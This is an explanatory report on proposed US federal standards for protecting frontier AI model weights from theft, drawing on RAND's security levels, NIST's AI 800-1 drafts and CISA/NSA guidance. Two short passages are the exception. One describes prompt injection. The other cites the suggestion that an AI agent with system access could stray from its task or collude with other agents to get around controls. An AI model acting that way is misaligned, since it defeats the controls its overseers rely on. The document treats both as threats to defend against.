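# Proposals for federal technical standards on protecting AI model weights from theft

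## What a federal standard for protecting model weights would be

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers called model weights. Anyone who copies those files can run the model without the company that built it. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and agencies in the United States have proposed ways for the federal government to define how well developers of the most capable models should guard these files. Some proposals would have an agency publish voluntary guidance, while others would set up a new office to enforce binding rules. People call all of these "standards," which causes a lot of confusion.

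### What a thief gains

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on AI defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs in response to its inputs. Developers produce these numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using enormous quantities of data. The finished weights therefore hold most of what the developer paid for. Researchers at RAND (2024), a policy research nonprofit, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

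Rebuilding such a model from scratch takes the computing power, data and algorithmic know-how that went into the original. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the design the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words of text). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

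The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company normally keeps its weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests through an interface, where it can refuse a request, look for patterns of misuse or close an account. It can do none of this to a copy running on somebody else's machines, and it cannot recall that copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. That count covers only leaks that became public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never been made public. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but it is a reason not to conclude much from the absence of known thefts.

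The harm a theft does to anyone besides the developer depends on what the model can do. Biden's order singled out "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. This is the right approach for theft, because a thief may be able to remove the safeguards.

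Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND pointed out that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of a public model. For other models, RAND concentrated on weights for practical reasons. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and much training data comes from public sources. Weights ran to terabytes in 2024, so a bulk transfer is easier to notice, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

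### Who might steal weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled a list of 38 ways to steal a model's weights. The methods include exploiting unpatched software, guessing passwords, bribery, extortion, planting job applicants and armed break-ins. The likely thieves differ in which of these methods they can carry out.

Ordinary criminals are more capable than one might expect. RAND gave the example of a $180 USB cable that allows full remote control of a device. Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to gain, and experts who disagreed about many other threats generally agreed that this one was significant. A rival firm that stole the weights would avoid the cost of training and might learn from the model. It could also try distillation, which means training its own model on another model's outputs to imitate it. Protecting the weights does little to prevent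 distillation, because it doesn't require access to the weights.

Foreign states are the hardest attackers to defend against. The Biden administration judged in its *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) that they "almost certainly" aimed to obtain and repurpose American AI advances, and it listed methods they had used before: research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary on company pledges made in 2023, had already cited warnings from Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

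RAND's experts agreed much more about what weak attackers could do than about strong ones. This matters when drafting a standard because protection that would stop a criminal gang may barely slow an intelligence service. RAND addressed this by defining five increasing levels of security, each matched to a class of attacker.

### Four kinds of instrument and three kinds of requirement

A guideline is advice that a company can legally ignore. A technical standard is a specification precise enough to check whether a product or an organisation meets it. It may come from a government agency or a private body, and it is not binding on its own. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under powers granted by law, with penalties for breaking it. A contract condition binds only the party that signs, usually in return for something it wants, such as a sale to the government.

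The same text can move from one of these categories to another, so a company reading a voluntary document might reasonably wonder whether it will become a rule. In the 2023 order, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". It also told the Department of Homeland Security to work NIST's AI risk framework into safety and security guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Officials had 240 days after those guidelines were completed to coordinate steps towards making all or part of them mandatory.

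A "federal" standard also does not have to be written by federal staff. NIST's stated objectives include promoting standards that non-government organisations develop and encouraging agencies at every level of government to rely more on voluntary consensus standards. An agency could adopt a privately written standard in a regulation or include it in a contract.

A document's requirements can be prescriptive, outcome-based or risk-informed, regardless of its legal force. A prescriptive requirement specifies a control, or safeguard, such as having two employees approve any copying of the weights. An outcome-based requirement specifies a result, such as preventing an intruder with one employee's stolen password from removing the weights, and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. A risk-informed requirement becomes stricter as the danger rises. RAND sketched one in suggesting that developers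 might in future vary their security measures according to each model's assessed risk, and protect potentially risky models by default until they have been assessed.

These categories overlap because a risk-informed scheme still needs requirements at each step, and those requirements can specify either controls or results.

### What each federal body can do

Most proposals turn first to NIST, a non-regulatory agency in the Department of Commerce. Some laws require federal agencies to follow NIST standards, according to IEEE's reference page *Nist Standards*, but state governments and private organisations mostly adopt them by choice. A 1995 law made NIST responsible for coordinating public and private work on technical standards, but the guide *U.S. Standards System* notes that NIST has no control or oversight over other federal agencies in that work.

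The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding directives, but these cover the civilian government's own computer systems. President Trump called for new directives in *Executive Order 14409*, signed in June 2026. CISA mainly offers private AI developers advice and services.

The National Security Agency (NSA) protects national security systems, the networks that carry the government's military and intelligence work. The June 2026 order also made its director responsible for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under a voluntary arrangement, developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. That access is subject to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements,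 which apply to the government as the recipient. The order makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it contains no rule on how developers should store or guard their weights, and its section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which like NIST is part of the Commerce Department, does have regulatory power. It controls exports of sensitive goods and technology, so it can restrict who abroad may receive them. That is a narrower power than regulating how a company in California secures its own servers.

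The body with the most experience writing security guidance cannot enforce it, and the bodies that can issue orders have authority over matters other than protecting model weights. Much of the disagreement between the proposals comes from their different solutions to this problem.

NIST also houses a specialised AI center, which began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The White House memorandum of October 2024 made it the government's main point of contact for AI companies willing to have their models tested. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* noted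 that it stayed inside NIST and remained industry's main contact for testing. Lutnick had explained his view of the center's purpose a few days earlier, saying of AI that "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The third name reflects Trump's order that the government call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, traced that change at the space agency NASA. By October 2026 the center was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

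The center's place in the government may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. If that happens, some of the people best placed to draft a federal standard will no longer answer to the Commerce Department.

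### From company pledges to a revoked order

Federal involvement with weight security began in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a "bridge to government action".

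The third of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerned weights. Companies would limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it, run a robust programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The access limit comes close to a prescriptive requirement, but the secure environment is a loosely worded outcome, with no definition of what would count as appropriate. The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover the weights of existing models.

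Under the commitment, insider-threat programmes were to be consistent with the protection that a company gave its most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets. This standard depends on each company's existing practices, so a firm with lax security could meet it by being equally lax about its weights. Even a careful firm would be protecting its weights according to their value to the business. RAND saw a problem with leaving such decisions entirely to a company's security team, because once a theft could harm the public, one team's idiosyncratic view of the threat has consequences far beyond the company.

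Executive Order 14110 followed on 30 October 2023 and gave NIST 270 days to produce its guidelines. That work led to the draft practices against model theft that NIST published in July 2024. The order also required developers of dual-use foundation models to report to the government on how they protected their weights.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden-era measures listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not automatically cancel what agencies had already produced under them. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The list did not include the company pledges, which the companies had said they intended to keep until regulations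 covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### Four questions to ask of any proposal

Proposals can be compared by who writes the requirements, whom they bind, how detailed they are and who checks that developers comply. The White House, for example, published the 2023 commitments after securing the companies' agreement, and they applied to the fifteen companies that signed. They contained three sentences on weights, and the meaning of one depended on the word "appropriately". The commitment on weights provided for no outside check, so the public had only each company's word that it was complying.

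## Voluntary guidance from NIST and CISA on model theft

Publishing advice is the quickest way for the government to explain what the 2023 pledges meant by an "appropriately secure environment." NIST wrote two drafts of such advice but appears never to have finished it. CISA and the NSA issued shorter guidance.

### The case for advice

NIST can publish advice without waiting for Congress. It released its first draft on 26 July 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). That was the last of the 270 days Biden's order allowed.

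Voluntary guidance is also easy to revise. NIST released a second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 15 January 2025, less than six months after the first. In it, the agency credited comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society.

Outcome-based advice can fit very different developers, which matters because the order defined dual-use foundation models broadly. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the definition's criteria on size and training method, or about 120 excluding narrowly specialised ones. They thought few of these, if any, posed serious risks. One mandatory list of controls for all of them would probably be excessive for most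 and too weak for the handful that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

Binding rules are also hard to write while the methods are still immature. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, pointed out that formal standards for achieving NIST's objectives did not yet exist. A government that relies on advice can still contribute to standards and share intelligence and technical expertise, as it does under self-regulation, one of RAND's four models for governing frontier AI security.

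Companies may have their own reasons to follow voluntary guidance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) listed several, including fewer lawsuits, easier recruitment, more investment and a better chance of winning government contracts. It cited a report by the consultancy Bain that organisations with an effective approach to responsible AI had twice the profit impact from AI of those without one. This is weak evidence that protecting weights is profitable, because the comparison was not about theft and well-run companies may be better at both responsibility and profit.

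SIIA warned, however, that legislators had begun to write NIST guidance into law, and it cited Colorado's AI act as an example. It urged NIST to draft each practice as though a regulator might require it.

### Objective 3 of NIST's first draft

The first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2024) covers the deliberate misuse of powerful models. Managing the risk of theft is the third of its seven objectives. For each objective, the draft suggests practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and documents that a developer could produce as evidence. It calls the practices "non-exhaustive examples of how organizations can meet the objectives". A developer can use other practices and document why they work at least as well.

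The institute's broad definition of model theft covers gaining unauthorised access to anything, such as a model's code or weights, that substantially helps someone recreate the model or its dangerous capabilities. It also covers breaking through security to use a model without taking a copy.

Objective 3 applies only where preventing theft is necessary to manage the risk of misuse. This excludes models that would be harmless if stolen and models whose weights are already public. The institute advised developers not to build a model whose safety relies on confidentiality until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

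Under Objective 1, a developer first draws up threat profiles, each describing an attacker, the capabilities that attacker would want and the harm they could do with them. The developer also estimates a planned model's capabilities by comparing it with existing models. Under Practice 2.1, it sets a threshold of unacceptable risk for each profile.

Under Practice 2.2, a developer that needs protection against theft to manage misuse defines its security goals and a timeline for reaching them. It also plans how it will change course if the risk becomes unacceptable before adequate security is available. The suggested document is a roadmap that describes the protections the developer expects to be feasible over time and what it will do if they fall short.

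Practice 3.1 is to assess the risk of theft by each relevant attacker, considering the attacker's resources, motives, tactics and sophistication. The institute cited RAND's study of weight theft here but did not adopt RAND's five security levels. It recommended that developers consider how well they follow cybersecurity best practices, and whether an insider might act maliciously or help an outsider. It also recommended that they consider penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break in. It suggested that developers write a summary of the evidence, including the results of any penetration tests.

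Practice 3.2 applies before a developer builds a model with greater dangerous capabilities. The developer combines its estimate of those capabilities with the estimated probability of theft, and compares the resulting risk with the level it is willing to tolerate. If the risk is too high, the institute recommended that the developer "adjust or halt further development" until it has theft under control. The developer repeats the assessment periodically, including before any decision that could make the model significantly more dangerous, and keeps a record of each assessment.

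Practice 3.3 is to maintain security sufficient to prevent theft. The institute recommended:

- protections designed for AI models, such as measures against the transfer of large amounts of data and against extraction attacks, in which an attacker reconstructs part of a model by querying it
- stronger security for models that pose a greater risk of misuse
- protections against insiders, such as limiting which employees can access the weights
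- considering existing US government guidance and international standards
- a fresh assessment before development if an earlier one found an unacceptable risk of theft

The suggested document is a summary of the security measures in place.

### Practice 3.2 with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A company is planning a model that could help an extremist group make a dangerous pathogen. The company has decided to accept no more than two expected deaths a year from this threat.

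Its security team estimates a 4% chance that the group will steal the weights within a year. Its biologists estimate that a group with the weights would have a 1% chance of carrying out an attack it could not otherwise have managed, and that the attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is:

0.04 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 4 deaths a year

This is twice the company's limit, so under Practice 3.2 it should adjust its plans or stop. It could remove dangerous biology from the training data or improve its security first. If new controls reduce the chance of theft to 1%, the expected toll falls to one death a year, and the company can go ahead.

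The following year it plans a more capable model, which would raise the group's chance of a successful attack to 5%. The company's security is as good as before, but the expected toll is now:

0.01 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 5 deaths a year

The company has to stop again. This is the best feature of Practice 3.2, because it makes security keep pace with capability and applies before the weights exist.

The institute did not give a formula for combining the estimates, and multiplying them is only the most natural reading. The result also depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. If the new controls had really reduced the chance of theft to 3%, the first model would still have exceeded the limit, and a company that has never detected a theft would struggle to tell 1% from 3%.

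Schuett and colleagues considered such estimates too unreliable to determine whether to deploy a model. They preferred that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, which require specific protections for a model that passes a given test of dangerous ability. A developer would then have to decide only whether its model had reached the threshold and whether the matching protections were in place. Risk estimates would help it choose those thresholds in advance.

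They also noticed an ambiguity in Practice 3.2. In the example, the 4% is a risk of theft, while the four deaths measure the risk of misuse. The institute recommended bringing the risk of theft itself within the company's "risk thresholds", although theft is only one of the factors that lead to harm. A company that took this literally might set the same maximum chance of theft for every model, however dangerous.

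### What the developer decides

The institute let the company choose the threshold. It recommended weighing a model's benefits against the risk of misuse and refining thresholds as circumstances changed, for instance when the expected benefits increased. The company in the example could therefore proceed by raising its limit from two deaths to five on the grounds that the new model would be more valuable.

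MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, was "especially excited" about the guidance on theft but objected to this part, arguing that independent experts and the public should at least be able to scrutinise the thresholds, and that qualified third parties should ideally set or approve them. Its sample threshold for releasing a model was no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the release would lead to more than 1,000 deaths.

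If the invented company applied this limit to theft over one year, its first model would pass even without the new controls, because a 4% chance of theft and a 1% chance of an attack give a 1 in 2,500 chance of catastrophe. The same model failed the company's own test, so the choice of threshold can matter as much as how good the security is.

MIRI admitted that no good methods existed for telling whether a developer had crossed such a threshold. For the most severe risks, it wanted developers to make an affirmative case that the model is safe, and an independent party to assess it. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* (2024) also called for more specific recommendations on threat profiles and risk thresholds.

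Developers had almost as much freedom in choosing controls. Practice 3.3 contains only one specific example of an insider control, limiting access to the weights. In an appendix on preventing misuse, the institute listed others for the most dangerous models, such as logging employees' interactions and requiring several employees to access a model together. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, requested more detailed guidance on theft.

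In another comment, Schuett and colleagues said that Practice 2.2 should mention physical security alongside cybersecurity and insider threats, and that developers should choose cloud providers that protect weights from theft. A provider that rents computers to many customers might expose a developer to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

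EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) proposed extending Objective 3 to data breaches, attacks that deliberately introduce bias into a model, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text hijack a model that reads it. EPIC reasoned that all of these could give an attacker information that endangers the public. That may be true, but they require different defences. Storing weights on an isolated system, for example, does not stop prompt injection. A section covering all these attacks might therefore offer less useful advice on each.

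The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on the second draft, supported the recommendation on insiders and suggested that the AI model itself could be an insider. An AI agent with legitimate access to a company's systems might depart from its intended task or collude with other agents to get around controls. The institute called this an underdeveloped area of research and thought it might fit better under the objective on monitoring misuse. Controls designed for people, such as background checks, are limited here because they don't help when the insider is software.

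Developers also decide how to show that they have followed the advice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested documents for this purpose but set no minimum test result and no procedure for government inspection. It recommended in Practice 7.2 that developers share information with independent recipients who could hold them to account, for example by publicising deficiencies, but developers would choose the recipients.

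MIRI wanted the documentation to be public by default, with restricted circulation for anything dangerous. SIIA worried that publishing details of misuse risks and how companies manage them could help attackers plan. This concern applies more strongly to theft than to most other risks, because a full penetration test report describes ways to break into a company's systems. MIRI's exception would cover such a report, which the company could show to a regulator or an auditor in confidence.

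EPIC pressed for strong incentives and accountability mechanisms to ensure that developers adopted the practices. Neither SIIA nor the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) made a specific proposal on theft, but CDT's comments on the second draft are still relevant to proving that developers follow the practices. CDT recommended that developers consult independent experts when they write threat profiles, and that NIST explain the purpose of each document, because vague paperwork often fails to achieve its goal.

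### What changed in January 2025

NIST's AI center rewrote Objective 3 in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), reducing its practices from three to two.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| Models covered | Those for which preventing theft is necessary to manage misuse | Those whose particular misuse risk warrants careful storage |
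| Assessing attackers | Resources, motives, tactics and sophistication | Motives and sophistication |
| Best practices used in the assessment | No examples | SP 800-53 and the Secure Software Development Framework, both from NIST |
| Penetration tests | Consider them | Consider them when relevant |
| Comparing risk with tolerance before development | A separate practice, with its own documentation | No separate practice |
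| Stopping development | Adjust or halt until theft risk is within the company's thresholds | Adjust or halt on learning of an increased risk, until it is under control |
| Strength of security | Proportionate to misuse risk | Commensurate with risk, "to the extent possible" |
| Controls on insiders | For example, limited access to weights | For example, limited access or two-party control |
| Outside standards | Consider US government guidance and international standards | The same, plus industry standards |
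| Reassessment | Before development, if the earlier result was unacceptable | As the company implements new measures |
| Documentation | Evidence on theft risk, risk assessments and security measures | Evidence on access risk and security measures, ideally with the standards used |

The most important change is that the second draft removed the old Practice 3.2. Under the second draft, developers still estimate how much unauthorised access would add to the risk of misuse, and the institute still advises them not to develop a model that relies on confidentiality until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. But Objective 3 no longer includes a formal comparison with the company's own threshold before development, or a record of that comparison.

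The second draft also has a weaker trigger for stopping. Under the first draft, the company's own calculation could be grounds for halting a project. The second recommends adjusting or halting the project when the company becomes aware of an increased risk, which is less likely if it does little to look for intruders.

The change from "model theft" to "unauthorized access" matters less. The institute kept most of the old definition and added a distinction between people who break into a system and legitimate users who misuse their access, for example by tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards.

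It similarly changed the first draft's plan for security goals with a timeline into a plan for information security and physical security "when appropriate". This added the reference to physical security that Schuett and colleagues had requested, but the general instruction to plan timelines no longer singled out security. Practice 2.1 had been about setting a threshold of unacceptable risk. It was now about matching expected capabilities to protections, which is close to the approach they preferred.

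The institute added that organisations could meet the objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks". It also acknowledged in a new footnote that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully with current science. It removed the recommendation in Practice 7.2 that developers give information to independent recipients who could hold them to account. Developers would instead share the information with other developers, companies using their models and others in the supply chain, as appropriate.

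Some parts became more demanding. In a new appendix on cyber misuse, the institute recommended that developers consider whether their security could keep out the attackers they had identified, potentially including nation states, if a break-in would defeat their other safeguards. It also added a section on how cloud providers could protect weights with physical security and cybersecurity, and check with developers that these measures matched the risk.

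NIST's announcement did not explain the changes to Objective 3, but it did say that NIST had adapted the guidelines for developers who publish their weights and had emphasised marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Both changes help to explain the words "if necessary". If anyone could download an equally dangerous model for free, stealing a company's model would add little to an attacker's abilities. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. None of this explains why NIST removed the comparison with a threshold even for companies that keep dangerous weights secret.

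### The missing final version

Trump revoked Biden's order five days after the second draft came out. The institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and Biden's October 2024 memorandum as grounds for the guidelines. Work did not stop immediately, and NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025 and still invited comments until 15 March. The announcement does not mention a final version.

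*New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news article with an update dated March 2026, described the draft guide as an active initiative as of August 2025. The article is of limited help, though, because the update also referred to the comment period as if it were still open, a year after it had closed. The update did not mention a final version, and NIST most likely never finalised AI 800-1.

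NIST can finish such documents quickly. Akin Gump noted that on the day NIST published the first draft of AI 800-1, it also issued final versions of three other guidance documents that it had released as drafts earlier in 2024.

After reports about the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) urged the White House to adopt a national security strategy for frontier AI that included stronger protection of model weights, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*.

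### Guidance from CISA and the NSA

Unlike AI 800-1, the guidance on weights from CISA and the NSA is finished. In November 2023 the two agencies joined Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and partners from other countries in publishing *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. The guidelines warn that attackers could obtain a model directly, by acquiring its weights, or reconstruct it indirectly, by querying it. They advise developers to use standard cybersecurity measures against the first and controls on the query interface against the second. They also recommend cryptographic hashes or signatures for model files, which reveal whether someone has altered a file but do not stop anyone from copying it.

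*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA published in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, is much more specific. It recommends hardening the interfaces used to access the weights, to make them more difficult to extract. It also recommends protecting the hardware that stores the weights, for example by disabling unneeded communication features. Finally, it recommends keeping the weights in isolated storage, such as a protected vault, a separate and highly restricted part of the network, or a hardware security module, which is a device that guards cryptographic keys and can enforce access rules.

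These measures are much closer to prescriptive requirements than anything in Objective 3, but the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else. A frontier developer could use the same measures, but it faces a harder problem because its researchers need to train, test and modify the weights, while a customer may only need to run them. Both documents are advisory, and neither includes a way to check whether a company has followed it.

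### NIST's control overlays and Cyber AI Profile

NIST published its final guidance on protecting weights in July 2024 in SP 800-218A, a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework. SP 800-218A recommends giving people and services only the access to weights that they need, monitoring weights that are not public, and storing them separately from training data. For greater risks, it suggests further measures such as encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. These controls are useful, but the document does not specify which class of attacker a given combination should stop.

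NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of hundreds of security and privacy controls for information systems of all kinds. In August 2025 a NIST concept paper proposed a series of overlays, each of which selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular use of AI. Most were for organisations that use AI models or agents, but the one most relevant to frontier weights was for AI developers. The paper described the intended uses and left the detailed controls for later.

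An overlay could solve part of the problem with Objective 3, because it would give developers specific controls that assessors could examine. SP 800-53 is also familiar to government contractors, and federal agencies already have to apply it to their own systems. A private developer could still ignore the overlay unless a contract or law required it.

The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is more outcome-based. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Protecting weights falls under the first task, as one of many concerns for organisations of every size. The profile can help a company organise its priorities, but it does not specify how to protect a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service. At the start of 2026, NIST had not finalised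 the profile or the overlay for developers.

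## Graded security levels drafted by RAND and its successors

NIST's drafts left each developer to decide which thieves to worry about and which safeguards would stop them. Two months before the first draft, RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024) had pointed out that general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation set its own goals, and that organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. The report therefore names five classes of attacker and lists the controls that a company would probably need to stop each one.

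### How RAND built the levels

The researchers first classified attackers by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. They then identified ways to steal weights. The 2023 interim report listed about 40, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and the final report lists 38 in nine categories. The categories cover methods such as hacking, bribery, break-ins, eavesdropping and tampering with suppliers. RAND included a method if it found a real attack that had used the method, if most of the experts who commented on the method thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

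The experts also helped score the feasibility of every method for every class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The imagined target was an average technology company with only widely available protections. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief would need other methods to steal them.

RAND used these scores to guide where it placed each control. For example, if a method scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, the defence against it first appeared at the fourth level. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the top two, so a company that worries only about criminals could overlook all eight. RAND then revised the lists with the experts over several rounds, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

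### The five levels

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Comparable operation | Examples of controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded data centres, external security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
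| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have fewer resources but more access) | Insider-threat programme, routine sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Occasional integrity tests of employees, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
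| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | Fully isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

RAND defined SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the other four. It defined the first four levels by what a system can "likely" thwart, but wrote only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

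A federal baseline at SL2 would not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the lowest level that covers them. RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. A company worried mainly about its own staff would therefore also have to pay for some defences against criminal syndicates.

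Under these levels, a company also can't make up for a weakness in one area with extra strength in another, because a thief who finds a forgotten, poorly protected copy of the weights doesn't need to attack the well-protected one.

### Who can copy the weights at each level

The rules on access to weights build from one level to the next. At SL1, a company gives people only the access they need, keeps a log and encrypts the weights as best it can. An employee with access might still keep a copy on a laptop.

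SL2 requires a company to keep the weights on servers, not laptops, track copies across its network, and record every sensitive interaction with them. Staff must use a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who they are, for the most sensitive actions. This makes it harder for an outsider to pose as an employee, but an employee with the right permissions can still take the weights.

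SL3 is meant to stop employees from stealing the weights. Authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. RAND also wanted companies to cut the number of people with access, which caused one of the sharper disputes among its experts. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to perhaps the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argued that better interfaces would ease the conflict by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to steal it.

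At SL4, RAND adds hardware protections to the software ones. It calls for confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 also includes hardware that limits how quickly data can leave the system.

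The experts disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits are attractive because they can greatly slow theft while still letting a small group use the model. Copying a two-terabyte file through a link capped at one megabit per second would take about six months, yet the same link could carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second, which is plenty for a research team. A company with millions of customers would need a much faster link, which would also let a thief copy the file sooner.

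At SL5, weights that are not serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection. Everyone enters the site under supervision, and strict rules on data transfer prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. For models that serve customers, RAND called for new devices, similar to hardware security modules, that could run a model without exposing its weights.

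### The status of RAND's benchmarks

RAND wrote that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are estimates of the minimum a system would need at each level, and a company may achieve the same protection in another way. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, calls them "preliminary" in its *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND took no position on which models need which level.

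Before ordering companies to meet SL3, a regulator would have to decide which models to cover and make the wording more precise. SL3 calls for an "elite external team" of testers with "substantial funding", and neither phrase is specific enough for an assessor to check.

RAND (2024) did give developers eight urgent priorities, most of which it thought feasible within about a year:

- write a security plan that covers all the main ways to steal weights
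- move every copy onto a small number of monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces to the model against copying
- run insider-threat programmes
- build several layers of defence
- hire outside testers who can realistically imitate the relevant attackers
- adopt confidential computing, the hardest of the eight

RAND also advised starting soon on defences against the strongest states, which might take five years to develop and install. It left government action outside the study's scope, but doubted that this work would happen unless somebody asked for it. It thought SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

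Later guidance has cited the levels without making them the baseline. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes RAND's recommendations as a relatively comprehensive source on protecting weights, but its general guideline is to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or a close equivalent, or the SP 800-53 baseline for high-impact systems.

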